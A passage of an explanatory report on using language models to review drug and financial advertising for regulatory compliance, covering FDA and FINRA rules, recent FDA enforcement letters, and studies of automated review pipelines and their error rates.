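# Language models as compliance reviewers of advertising in regulated industries

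## What does a promotional reviewer check, and who has to approve?

In promotional review, a regulated firm such as a drug maker or stockbroker checks its advertising and sales material against the rules, before or after use. Customers can rarely test a medicine or an investment before committing to it, so regulators hold firms to what their advertisements lead people to believe. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees prescription drug advertising. Congress gave it that power in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster abroad, according to an FDA training course for health professionals. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, oversees its member firms' advertising. Both rely on the firm to make the first check, and most material reaches the public before anyone outside the firm has reviewed it.

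Firms have begun to give part of this work to automated reviewers. These systems use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read promotions and report possible violations. The difficulty of this task depends on what counts as a violation.

### Three ways to break the rules

Suppose a company sells a tablet called Ostrivane (the drug is invented) for rheumatoid arthritis. Under its approved label, Ostrivane is for adults whom methotrexate, a common first treatment, has not helped enough, and they take the two drugs together. The clinical trials measured relief at week 24. The label also has a boxed warning, the gravest kind, about life-threatening infections. The company puts this on a web page, beneath a large photograph of a woman digging her garden, with the last line in small grey type:

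> **Rheumatoid arthritis? Get your mornings back.**
>
> Ostrivane: one tablet a day, and relief from week two.
>
> Infections have occurred in patients taking Ostrivane. See full prescribing information.

"Relief from week two" is a false or unsupported claim because the company has no evidence of relief before week 24. FDA teaches this kind of violation with a fictional antibiotic, advertised on a placard at a sponsored lunch with a success rate of 91 percent when the package insert lists 81 percent. A careful reader with the label open will usually find such an error because they can look up the phrase.

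The grey line makes the page's account of benefit and risk unbalanced. The infections appear in tiny type under a bold headline, without the word "life-threatening". According to *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion, a drug advertisement must present side effects with prominence and readability reasonably comparable to those of its effectiveness claims. Typography, contrast and white space all count toward that comparison.

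The page also omits the methotrexate. An omission is a missing fact, such as a risk, a fee or a limit on who benefits, whose absence makes the promotion misleading. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes a real case, a March 2026 letter from FDA to the drug maker Amneal about a patient brochure for Alymsys, a cancer drug. The brochure listed general types of cancer but left out which groups of patients the drug is for and the chemotherapy they must have with it. FDA objected that a reader would think the drug worked in various cancers, or without chemotherapy.

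The federal regulation, FDA's *Prescription Drug Advertising*, covers all three separately. An advertisement fails if it is false or misleading about side effects or effectiveness, lacks a fair balance between them, or omits facts that are material in light of what it claims. The securities rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, is similar. Firms may not make false or exaggerated claims, must treat risks and potential benefits in a balanced way, and may not omit a material fact if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. The Ostrivane page would break that rule too if it advertised a bond fund instead of a tablet, with a sales charge in place of the methotrexate.

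### Net impression

If the company partly corrects the page by deleting "relief from week two", restoring "life-threatening" and setting the risk line in larger type, every sentence will be true. A reader will still think that anyone with rheumatoid arthritis can take one tablet, on its own, and return to gardening. That belief is the page's net impression, meaning what the promotion as a whole leads its audience to believe.

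*Presenting Risk Information in Prescription Drug and Medical Device Promotion* (FDA, 2009) defines the net impression of a promotional piece as "the message communicated by all elements of the piece as a whole". In one of its examples, a television advertisement for a cholesterol drug gives the major side effects accurately in a voice-over, but accompanies them with quick cuts of contented patients and loud, upbeat music. FDA thinks viewers may not take in the risks. It judges a piece by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. If the piece has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, a principle FDA borrows from the Federal Trade Commission.

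That guidance is still a draft after seventeen years (FDA, *OPDP Regulatory Information*), but the agency applies the idea anyway. The law firm AGG reviewed five letters that FDA sent within about six weeks, and its *Gimme Shelter* (2026) calls net impression the governing standard. Adding true information does not necessarily fix a misleading piece. FDA Law Blog's *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (2026) describes FDA's objection to a video for the TOBI Podhaler, an inhaled antibiotic. The voice-over suggested that patients could use it "in the car" or "anywhere", though the approved instructions call for good lighting and stable conditions. The video included some information on how to use the device, but FDA decided that this did not correct the impression.

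So a reviewer has to judge a promotion as a whole. The half-corrected Ostrivane page would pass if each sentence were checked separately. To reject it, the reviewer needs the label, to know what is missing, and the full layout, including the photograph. The reviewer also has to consider the audience. FDA takes into account that doctors know things patients do not, and FINRA expects firms to fit their explanations to their readers.

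### How a drug company approves a promotion

The in-house process is usually called medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review. Smita Kurne, a consultant at Tata Consultancy, describes it in a two-part pharmaphorum article on speeding it up with AI (*Part 1* and *Part 2*). The details differ from firm to firm, but the outline is as follows.

The marketing team writes a draft and attaches a reference to each claim. The medical reviewer checks whether published, well-designed trials support the claim, whether the statistics and endpoints are right, and whether the cited paper bears on the sentence that cites it. The regulatory reviewer compares the draft with the approved label and judges the balance of benefit and risk. The lawyer looks for superlatives, missing disclaimers, trademark problems and defamatory remarks about competitors' products. The draft goes back to marketing with comments,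 often more than once, until the reviewers approve it. For Ostrivane, the medical reviewer should have rejected "week two", and the regulatory reviewer should have asked why the draft left out methotrexate.

The reviewer checks most of this against the drug's label. The manufacturer drafts the label, and FDA reviews and approves it as part of the drug application, as FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic and Non-Electronic Format* (2022) explains. FDA does not approve promotional material in this way. *Rx Drug Promotion and the Clear, Conspicuous, and Neutral Final Rule* (Boyle, 2024), by an FDA lawyer, lists "FDA approves ads" as a common misconception. But when a company first uses promotional material, it must submit the material to FDA on Form FDA 2253, together with the current prescribing information.

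FDA receives some promotional materials before companies use them. If a drug came to market under accelerated approval, a faster route for serious conditions, the company must submit its promotional materials to FDA before using them. FDA can also require pre-approval as part of a compliance action, though this is rare. Any company may ask for advisory comments on a draft. For the main materials of a product launch, FDA aims to reply within 45 calendar days, after five business days of screening. Otherwise, FDA's review and any resulting action generally come after the material has appeared in public, as FDA staff acknowledged some years ago in Pharmaceutical Executive.

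These FDA rules govern the advertisement and its submission. They do not prescribe who inside the company must approve it.

### How a broker-dealer approves a promotion

FINRA's rule specifies who must approve a promotion. A broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself) must first classify what it has written. Anything that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, whether it is a billboard or a mass email. An "appropriately qualified registered principal", meaning a supervisor who holds the relevant FINRA registration, must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. This requirement is called pre-use approval. In July 2026, FINRA proposed to stop requiring it for every retail communication.

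Posts in an online interactive forum are already exempt, as are communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. For the rest, the firm keeps a copy with the dates of use, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval.

Some material then goes to FINRA's advertising department, on a timetable that depends on the firm and the product:

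- A firm in its first year of membership files its widely published retail material at least 10 business days before first use.
- Fund advertisements with performance rankings of the fund company's own making also go in 10 business days ahead, and the firm holds them back until it has made any changes FINRA specifies.
- Most other fund advertisements go in within 10 business days after first use.

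FINRA staff answer each filing with a letter on whether it meets the standards. *Communications with the Public* (2026), the FINRA notice that contains the July proposal, reports that about 69 percent of 1,295 first-year filings from 2023 to 2025 were noncompliant, which gives staff some reason to watch newcomers. Much material never has to be filed with FINRA, and its main safeguard is the principal's approval, backed by occasional spot checks.

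In both industries, British rules assign approval to a named person or a firm. Under the drug industry's code of practice, a company may not issue promotional material until a named signatory, normally a doctor or pharmacist, has examined the final version and certified that it presents the facts about the medicine fairly and truthfully. In finance, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars a business without regulatory authorisation from promoting investments to the public unless an authorised firm approves the content or an exemption applies. Since February 2024, a firm has generally needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority to approve promotions for outside businesses.

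### Where a language model can go

A model can enter these workflows at four points, and they differ in how much a person still reads.

As a drafting aid, a language model helps marketing staff write, for example by suggesting compliant wording for a phrase that reviewers have rejected before. People then review the draft as before. As a pre-screen, the model checks the finished draft before human reviewers see it and flags possible problems. Kurne, writing in pharmaphorum, suggests having it match each claim against the label, check that the references support the claims, look for risks that the label lists but the draft omits, and compare the type sizes used for benefits and risks. Commercial products already do similar work. Human reviewers still read every piece, along with the model's notes.

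When a model sorts incoming material, it determines what people review. Kurne's scheme in pharmaphorum divides the material into pieces that need a full review, an abbreviated one, or possibly none. The last group includes local versions of promotions that the company has already approved globally. If the model finds no localisation error in such a version, it goes straight to approval "without any need for manual review", so nobody has read that version even if someone signs it off. This seems inconsistent with her statement in the same article that critical judgement by a medical professional is always necessary.

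An automated approver is an automated reviewer that can clear a promotion for publication without a person reading it first. A firm can end up with one unintentionally, because a sorter that marks some promotions as needing no human review is an automated approver for those promotions. It is therefore better to check whether a person read each promotion than to go by what the firm calls the tool. FINRA evidently thinks firms may use AI anywhere from drafting to approval, since it asks members how they use AI to "generate, supervise, review or approve" communications.

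### False passes and false flags

A reviewer, human or automated, can let through a promotion that breaks the rules (a false pass) or mark a compliant one as violating (a false flag).

False flags take time to resolve and can make an advertisement worse. A company that responds to one by adding side effects that are not on the label may draw attention away from the serious ones, a problem that FDA calls over-warning. But people notice false flags and can correct them, because the marketing team will dispute them and the human reviewer who looks into them can overrule the model.

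No comparable check follows a false pass, where an automated reviewer approves a promotion that breaks the rules. Suppose 100 of 1,000 promotions break the rules, and the reviewer correctly judges 90% of the violating pieces and 90% of the compliant ones. It flags 180 pieces, 90 of them wrongly, and people discover those mistakes when they read the flagged pieces. It passes the other 820, including 10 that break the rules. Someone looking for those 10 would have to read 82 passed pieces, on average, to find one.

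The proportion of violations in that example is plausible. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use, and found 10 percent noncompliant. The rule required a principal to approve each one before filing, so principals had wrongly approved about 17,000 of them, although FINRA's count includes technical slips as well as substantive violations. In 2025, FINRA staff took 15 business days on average to review a filing. If a firm filed on the last day allowed, a misleading fund advertisement could run for about five weeks before anyone outside the firm objected.

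In that time people may have bought the fund or asked their doctor for the drug, and a correction does not undo the purchase or the prescription. The firm also faces consequences. In an untitled letter, the milder of FDA's two kinds, the agency asks the company to stop using the piece and anything else with the same or similar violations. In a warning letter, it also asks for new material to correct the message. According to FDA's course, court action can lead to seizures, fines and prosecution.

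An undetected false pass can also lead to others. In the process Kurne outlines in pharmaphorum, accepted claims go into a library. The company reuses these claims, and the model learns from them what is acceptable. If "relief from week two" gets into the library, the next Ostrivane advertisement can repeat it, and the model will find a match.

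## What does the enforcement record show that human reviewers miss?

Anyone judging an automated reviewer needs to know how well people do the same job. The best public evidence comes from regulators, who look at promotions after a firm's own reviewers have approved them. This evidence is good for identifying the kinds of violation that reviewers miss, but rather poor for estimating how often they miss them.

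### What principals let through

FINRA's figures are the closest thing to an error rate, because its staff review every communication that firms have to file, compliant or not. The noncompliance rate was 10 percent, as noted earlier, for material that firms filed after first use, and 24 percent for the 4,501 communications that they filed before first use from 2023 to 2025. The 4,501 include the 1,295 first-year filings, of which 69 percent were noncompliant. If firms followed the rule, a principal had approved all of these noncompliant communications too.

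First-year firms account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 failures behind the 24 percent rate. Without them the rate drops to about 6 percent, which is lower than the rate for material already in use. A new firm has to file everything it distributes widely, such as its website, while established firms mostly file advertisements for particular products, so staff are judging the two kinds of firm on different material. Inexperienced principals may also contribute to new firms' higher failure rate.

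The 10 percent figure also comes from a narrow set of filings. Only 593 firms filed anything, and at least half of them filed eight communications or fewer. The average was 299, so a small number of large filers must have supplied most of the total. About 150,000 of the roughly 173,000 filings concerned mutual funds and other investment companies. FINRA's count includes technical slips, but FINRA gives no separate figure for them. Its staff can also be wrong. When FINRA asked for comments on its rules, some commenters brought up the consistency of staff reviews.

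Even without those complications, the 10 percent would not show what share of violations principals catch. Suppose a principal approves 1,000 communications and 100 of them break the rules. If she also sent back 25 violating drafts, she caught 25 of 125 violations, or 20 percent, but if she sent back 900, she caught 90 percent. FINRA sees the same 1,000 approved communications in both cases. A vendor's claim that its automated reviewer catches 90 percent of violations therefore doesn't show that it beats principals, whose catch rate is unknown. Comparing the two would require giving both the same drafts.

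The filing data also do not show whether pre-use approval is worth its cost. FINRA proposes to let firms decide which retail communications need it. FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, because the content standards would stay the same and firms would have to train staff and monitor what they publish. That may be right, but every communication in the data was supposed to have a principal's approval, so there is no unapproved group for comparison.

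Other financial regulators publish totals or individual cases. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports that firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions in 2024 after it intervened, nearly twice the 10,008 in 2023. The increase could have occurred because firms complied less or because the regulator checked more closely.

In August 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, penalised Titan Global Capital Management for advertising annualised returns of up to 2,700 percent on its website. Titan had calculated the figure for a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that its first three weeks of returns would repeat for a whole year, and didn't tell readers this. Any reviewer who asked where the figure came from should have stopped it. Titan paid a penalty of $850,000 and gave up about $192,000 more.

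### FDA's campaign since September 2025

FDA receives drug promotions on Form 2253 but, unlike FINRA, does not respond to each filing. It writes to the companies whose material it objects to, and for years it sent few letters. According to eMarketer's *Pharma TV ads face rising FDA enforcement* (2026), which cites the professional society RAPS, FDA had not sent more than 11 letters in any year since 2014. Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025) counts five letters in 2023 and five in 2024.

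On 9 September 2025, the White House issued a memorandum on drug advertising and FDA announced a crackdown, with "approximately 100 cease-and-desist letters". Published counts of this first wave differ. Levy and Wicks (2025), in *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*, found 75 letters on FDA's website a week later. ProPharma's *FDA’s Crackdown on Drug Advertising* gives a total of 60 for the year after FDA posted another 11 on 25 September. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters*, reports more than 100 letters to drug manufacturers.

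Timing explains part of the difference, since FDA posted the letters in batches. National Law Review's *What to Watch* (2025) reports that three September letters appeared only in late November. But most of the difference comes from who received the letters. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that 58 of the warning letters of 9 September concerned advertising for compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and FDA does not approve. Those letters went to online retailers, telehealth companies and pharmacies. Manufacturers received 74 letters in all of 2025. Five came before 9 September and four date from November and December, which leaves about 65 for September.

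FDA's records fit that figure. Its official list, *Untitled Letters*, includes 52 letters dated 9 September, which concern only about 40 drugs because some, such as Jardiance, drew three letters each. So "more than 100" is right for the whole wave, and about 65 is right for the companies with the kind of promotional review process described earlier.

| Period | FDA letters to drug manufacturers about promotion |
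|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 1 January to 8 September 2025 | 5 |
| 9 September to 31 December 2025 | 69 |
| 1 January to 28 July 2026 (untitled letters only) | 21 |

The pace has since fallen, though not to its old level. GRIP's *FDA maintains aggressive pace on drug‑ad enforcement in 2026* (2026) counts 18 letters in the first half of the year, and FDA Law Blog counted the July letters as the 20th and 21st. More have followed. RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* describes one about a morning television segment in which the gymnast Simone Biles, speaking for the company Arcutis, praised the drug Zoryve without mentioning its risks.

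FDA's objections to drug advertising rose sharply on one day in September because the agency decided to object to more of it, not because the advertising had suddenly become much worse. FDA Law Blog suspects that the agency now has internal quotas, and points out that the TOBI Podhaler video, which drew a letter in July 2026, carries a reference number from 2022. If the company had been using the video since then, FDA either had not looked at it for four years or had seen no reason to object. The company's reviewers made the same decision throughout, but it counts as a failure only once FDA objects.

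### What FDA objects to

By King & Spalding's count, 42 of the 74 letters to manufacturers in 2025 concerned television advertisements and 16 concerned promotion to health professionals. The firm lists the presentation of risk first among the charges. Some advertisements left out a risk, but FDA more often objected to how a television advertisement handled its major statement, the part that tells viewers the drug's main risks. It said the text was too small or the pictures were too distracting, with quick camera movements, dancing and, in some cases, romantic meetings.

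King & Spalding do not give the share of letters that cite missing or minimised risk. Covington summarises nine untitled letters dated between 27 March and 22 June 2026, and FDA objects to missing or minimised risk in seven of them. Nine letters are too few to estimate the overall share, but *Twelve Years' Experience with Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs in Canada* (2009) had already called this the most frequent violation in the United States.

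FDA's other recurring charges are these:

- **Overstated benefit.** The website for Niktimvo, a treatment for a complication of transplants, told patients that 75 percent of people had a response. All 59 of those people had partial responses, and nobody had a complete one.
- **Oversimplified instructions.** Sheppard Mullin's *What to Watch* (2026) describes letters about Vyvgart Hytrulo, an injected drug. FDA thought its advertising made the injection look easier than it is. The law firm takes the lesson to be that a company should be careful about reducing the process to the time an injection takes, or showing it alongside people on the go.
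- **Implied wider use.** A television advertisement for the schizophrenia drug Cobenfy addressed people who "still have symptoms". According to Covington, FDA read this as a suggestion that the drug works when other treatments have failed, which the company had not demonstrated.

Some of these failures are errors that a reviewer with the label open should have caught. A video on treating lung cancer with Photofrin, a light-activated drug, told doctors that they "may" clear away dead tissue if some tumour remains. The label requires this step after each light treatment because the debris can block the airway.

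But in six of the nine letters, FDA acknowledged that the piece included the correct information and found that this was not enough. For example, the full approved use appeared at the bottom of a Facebook advertisement, or in small type for about five seconds at the end of a video. This pattern is probably the most useful thing in the letters for anyone designing a review process, because a person working through a checklist would find the approved use present and tick the box, and so would an automated reviewer with the same checklist.

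Earlier warnings have not always prevented further problems. In 2025, FDA wrote to Taiho, the maker of the cancer drug Lytgobi, about efficacy claims on its website, after raising similar concerns in advisory comments in 2022. FDA sent Sprout a warning letter about Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women, in 2020 and another in 2025 over a post by the company's chief executive. It also sent letters about Amvuttra and Photofrin in September 2025 and again by the following June.

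### The Turalio video

On 24 November 2025, FDA wrote to Daiichi Sankyo about a video promoting its drug Turalio. Hardly any sentence in the video is at fault on its own. The drug treats tenosynovial giant cell tumour, a growth in and around the joints, in adults with severe symptoms whom surgery is unlikely to help. Its label has a boxed warning about liver damage.

The video is about Siobhan, a patient who loves gardening. In an animated flashback, she kneels among strawberries in a bright garden, then struggles to stand. Vines wrap around her leg and arm and pull her down while the garden dies and the music turns tense. Later, in a dark tunnel, a blue and green dragonfly frees her as she recalls learning about Turalio. She skips toward the light, the flowers bloom, the vines disappear, and she picks up her gardening basket again.

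FDA accepted that this might be true to Siobhan's own experience but objected that viewers would expect the same for themselves. In the main trial, the tumour had shrunk by a set amount or disappeared by week 25 in 38 percent of the 61 patients assigned to Turalio. It had disappeared in only 15 percent, about nine people. FDA acknowledged that the overall response rate (shrinkage or disappearance) reached 61 percent in a longer follow-up. The trial also used questionnaires to measure physical function and stiffness, but 43 percent of the data were missing on each, so FDA considered the results uninterpretable. The company had no sound evidence that patients in general could go back to living as they had before the tumour.

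Daiichi Sankyo showed the approved use on screen. Throughout the testimonial, it also ran a disclaimer that outcomes may vary with each patient's clinical profile and history. FDA decided that the disclaimer did not correct the impression.

A reviewer could plausibly approve this video, because its script gives no response rate to check against the label. Siobhan says that everything was difficult, that the treatment made her feel "beyond hopeful", and that she is optimistic about the future. The promise of a full recovery comes from the vines letting go, the change in the music and the return of the flowers. The title also includes the words "2025 BW Label Update", which suggests that the company had recently revised the video to match a change in the boxed warning. If so, its reviewers may have been focusing on the warning text when they last approved it.

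Daiichi Sankyo took the video down, according to Fierce Pharma's *Daiichi Sankyo receives FDA untitled letter taking aim at Turalio*. FDA later closed the matter, writing that the company appeared to have addressed the violations.

### From a letter back to the reviewer

An FDA letter is evidence that the agency objects to something a company published, or something the agency attributes to the company, but the letter alone does not show that a reviewer missed anything.

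Some violations may occur in material that no reviewer saw, and a better reviewer, human or automated, would not catch those. In 2025, FDA sent warning letters to Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk over a 42-minute Oprah Winfrey special on weight loss, in which company executives and paid medical consultants appeared. FDA held the companies responsible for what the consultants said, although King & Spalding note that the companies had not sponsored the programme and that the consultants appeared to be speaking for themselves. Sprout had not submitted its chief executive's post to FDA when the post appeared, so that may not have been reviewed either.

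In some cases, the reviewer may have seen the problem and the company went ahead anyway. When FDA has already told a company what it thinks of a claim and a similar one appears later, oversight is not the likeliest explanation. The company may disagree with FDA, or may have judged that a letter was improbable, which was reasonable before September 2025. Nobody outside the company can distinguish these cases from an honest miss, because FDA's letters do not describe the internal review. A language model might catch an oversight, but a company that knowingly takes a risk can overrule the model as easily as it can overrule its lawyer.

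FDA may also be wrong. A letter sets out the agency's allegations, and the public seldom sees the company's response. FDA's list of untitled letters goes back to 2017, and only one entry has a response attached. Withdrawing the piece usually costs a company less than contesting the letter. Some lawyers have criticized FDA's reasoning, however. The law firm Sheppard Mullin calls the agency's case against the Wegovy slogan "Live Lighter" thin, since people who take the drug do lose weight, and Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026) argues that another recent letter conflicts with a position FDA took more than 20 years ago.

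These firms advise the industry, so I would treat their views with some skepticism. Still, FDA Law Blog's complaint about the July letter on Beyfortus, an injection that protects infants against the respiratory virus RSV, seems to me a fair example of the difficulty.

The company's emails to health professionals referred to "RSV disease", although the approved use is preventing RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract. The emails also stated the approved use in full. If specialists in drug advertising law cannot agree that such an email misleads anyone, a reviewer who passed it did not clearly make a mistake.

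FDA publishes its objections to promotions but not its approvals. A promotion that never drew a letter may be compliant, or FDA may not have looked at it closely, and the published letters don't show which. This makes the letters a poor source for estimating violation rates and an awkward one for testing an automated reviewer. A test built from the 2025 letters would contain more television advertisements than all other promotions combined and no examples that FDA had cleared, so a model that flagged every promotion would get a perfect score.

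## How does a language model review a promotion?

Systems built for promotional review tend to divide the work into steps. The software extracts the text and images from the draft. It picks out the rules that may apply, since a firm can have hundreds, and asks the model whether the draft breaks each one. It then combines the answers into a verdict and gives the human reviewer the model's reasons. Mistakes in the early steps can affect the verdict, because the model can't check small print that the software failed to extract or apply a rule it wasn't given.

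### Reading the draft

Many of FDA's recent objections concern type size, pictures and music. An automated reviewer can catch these problems only if the relevant details are preserved when the promotion is converted into a form the model can process. According to IntelligenceBank's *Frequently Asked Questions and Limitations*, its tool reads text inside images "provided the resolution is sufficient". On the Ostrivane page, the small grey line about infections is the text most likely to be missed. If the tool missed it, it would report that the page has no risk information, and the marketing team would soon point out the mistake. But if the tool missed an unsupported claim in the small print, it would pass the page and nobody would report the mistake.

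More information is lost when the promotion is a video. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou developed for advertisements of 5 to 45 seconds. To prepare training examples, its developers take 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, compare them with seven descriptions of risk, such as "false marketing", and keep three, normally one from each third of the video. They add a transcript of the speech but leave out on-screen text, because automatic recognition of it was too noisy. FDA objected to one drug video that showed the full approved use only in small type for about five seconds at the end. If that video had lasted 45 seconds, one or two of the 16 frames would have contained the text, and the system could easily have kept a different frame from the last third. A transcript of the Turalio video would also omit the change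 in the music.

A model may overlook important details even when it receives the whole promotion. For *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,992 real posts from the Chinese platform Rednote, with their pictures and comments. Of these, 612 were covert advertisements, some with the purchase link hidden in an image or a comment. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models tested without extra training, found 84 percent of the covert advertisements (recall), but only 46 percent of the posts it flagged were covert advertisements (precision). Precision was low partly because covert advertisements made up a small share of the posts. The newest model named in the paper is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so current models may do considerably better.

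### Selecting the rules

Language models learn many rules in training but don't recall them reliably. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was given text promoting an unapproved cancer drug with claims of miraculous results. The model rated the text safe, "with mild caution". When the prompt included the relevant rules, it flagged the drug's lack of approval and the anecdotal evidence.

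A single case is weak evidence, but *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Epstein wrote 142 questions about Australian clinical rules and put them to 28 models between July and October 2026, first without help and then with the governing clause. Without the clause, the models answered between 51.5 and 92.7 percent correctly. Of 791 failures, 684 disappeared once the model had the clause. Epstein traced the source of 153 wrong answers from the July run. About two-thirds gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, and another fifth gave a foreign rule. Most of the questions concern subsidies, billing and vaccines, but a model that recalls an old vaccination schedule could presumably recall an old advertising rule too.

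Epstein supplied the right clause every time, but an automated reviewer has to find the clause in the firm's requirement library, its written list of rules, and then check the draft against the right label or approved claim. Holah (2026), in *From automation to oversight*, writes that drug companies' reference libraries often contain duplicate and outdated documents. He manages a review business at IQVIA, which sells help with this problem, but the complaint is plausible. pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR*, by the founder of another vendor, describes a folder with three versions of a product's messaging, only one of which is approved. A model that retrieves the wrong version can give the wrong verdict even if it checks the draft carefully.

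Some systems also have to select which parts of a drug label to read, because they can't take in a full label at once. The 700 labels in *FDARxBench* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about drug labels, average about 7,700 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

### The Capital One study

Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, give figures for both selecting the rules and applying them. They work at the American bank Capital One and built their system to review marketing drafts such as emails. One of their example requirements is that advertising for a deposit account must clearly disclose the account's fees and, if the bank waives a fee for a promotional period, the date the fee begins.

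The first stage selects 50 of 460 requirements. An embedding model converts each draft and each requirement into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then keeps the 50 requirements most similar to the draft. On average, those 50 included 89 percent of the relevant requirements. The researchers chose 50 as the smallest number that kept at least 80 percent of the relevant requirements for 80 percent of the drafts, which means that up to one draft in five could lose more than a fifth of its relevant requirements.

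The true figure may be lower than 89 percent because the larger model that decided which requirements were relevant, Llama 3.3 70B, considered only the 100 that an off-the-shelf embedding model had ranked closest to each draft. A relevant requirement ranked 101st or lower would not have counted as missed. The first stage also cuts off long texts, at a little under 300 words for the better embedding model. The researchers report that this did not affect their results, but fine print in real advertising often comes last, where it could be cut off.

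In the second stage, a language model receives the draft with one requirement, writes out its reasoning and answers "True" for a violation or "False" for none. To create test material, the researchers had a large model insert a violation into a clean draft while changing as little as possible. They had it remove violations in the same way, then confirm the result. Each test item paired a draft with a requirement, and the set had 2,162 violating pairs and 2,162 compliant ones.

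The researchers trained two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The best version of the larger model reached 67 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its recall was 74 percent, meaning it missed about 560 of the 2,162 violations. Its precision was 64 percent because it also wrongly flagged about 890 of the 2,162 compliant pairs. One version of the smaller model had a recall of 92 percent but an accuracy of 50 percent, because it flagged nearly everything.

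If the two stages err independently, the system catches 0.89 × 0.74, or about 66 percent, of violations and misses the other 34 percent. The errors may not be independent, since a rule with an unclear connection to the draft could be hard both to retrieve and to apply. The system could miss as few as 26 percent of violations if the errors overlap completely, or as many as 37 percent if they don't overlap at all. These figures are only estimates, because the researchers did not run the two stages together on the same violations.

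These numbers don't show how well a reviewer that a firm might buy today would perform. The drafts in the second stage were synthetic, and the labels came from another model, which could have misjudged some of them. The researchers kept only the cases that the model confirmed, which probably removed many borderline ones. Most importantly, models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In Epstein's test, Llama 4 Maverick, a newer and much larger model from the same maker, had the lowest unaided score of the 28 models.

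Stronger models still make mistakes when they apply a rule. Every model in Epstein's test scored at least 90 percent on the questions he could compare when given the exact clause, and the best made no errors. But the answer to one question depended on a clause with an exception for "exceptional circumstances", and 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied. Advertising rules rely heavily on such qualifications, including the materiality test in FINRA's rule on omissions.

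### Passing by default

Software has to extract a verdict from the model's text, and sometimes it can't. Purpura and colleagues mention in a footnote that they counted such answers as "False", meaning no violation. A live system with the same setting would record a failed check as a pass.

The study's best model failed to follow the required format in 5.5 percent of its answers, or about 240 of the 4,324. At most, those 240 answers counted as passes by default, but some may still have been readable. Another model followed the format only 14 percent of the time but caught 56 percent of violations, which would be impossible if every badly formatted answer had counted as a pass.

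These failures may also be more common where review matters most. The system limits each answer to 500 tokens, and the model seems more likely to reach that limit before giving a verdict when the draft is complicated. Someone who looks only at the final list of passes and flags wouldn't know this had happened.

Leading models also produce unreadable answers, though rarely. Epstein found six in nearly 8,000 attempts, all from two Anthropic models. In two of the six, the model had given an answer and then a corrected one, and the software couldn't process both. Epstein reported the unreadable answers separately instead of scoring them. He also let the models decline to answer, because a firm can send a declined question to a person. A system that reviews promotions can likewise pass a draft only when it receives a clear "no violation" for every rule, and send all other drafts to a human reviewer.

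### Combining the verdicts

A draft usually has to satisfy several rules, and the simplest approach is to stop it if the model finds a violation of any of them. The chance of wrongly stopping a compliant draft therefore grows with the number of rules checked. The test drafts in the first stage of the Capital One study had about ten relevant requirements each. If the model wrongly flagged only 2 percent of compliant draft-requirement pairs, and the errors were independent, a fully compliant draft would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag. If the system checked all 50 retrieved requirements at that error rate, the chance would be 64 percent. At the 41 percent error rate of the study's best model, almost no compliant draft would pass even ten checks.

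A firm that gets too many false flags can require stronger evidence before the system stops a draft, but more violations will then pass. Some researchers have tried to improve the individual judgements instead. *ARGUS* (2026) has one model argue that an advertisement breaks the rules and another defend it, while a third, given the policy, decides between them. The system uses these decisions to correct old labels and train its reviewer.

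Ordinary software settings can also change the result. Bynder's *Brand Compliance Agent*, a support page for a tool that checks marketing material, recommends separate result fields for different markets so that agents don't overwrite each other's results. If a firm used a single field, a pass under one country's rules could replace a failure under another's. Results can also change when a check is repeated. Epstein ran the same test twice on one model, and 8 of 284 results differed.

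Combining the results of rule-by-rule passes also won't reveal a misleading net impression like the one the half-corrected Ostrivane page gives. In at least one check, the model has to be given the whole page and the label and asked what a patient would conclude.

### A right verdict with a wrong reason

Human reviewers rely on the model's reasons to decide whether a flag is justified and what to change. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) tested both verdicts and reasons on 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands. They removed labels such as "#ad" from the 592 openly disclosed advertisements. Experts sorted the other posts into 127 undisclosed advertisements and 424 ordinary posts.

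Three small commercial models had to decide whether each post was an advertisement and justify the answer under the Dutch advertising codes. They received either only the names of two codes, the full text, or the full text with official explanations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5 nano reached 0.92. A simple statistical model that used only words and word pairs scored 0.88, slightly better than GPT-4.1 nano. On 95 posts that the experts had found ambiguous, no model scored above 0.80.

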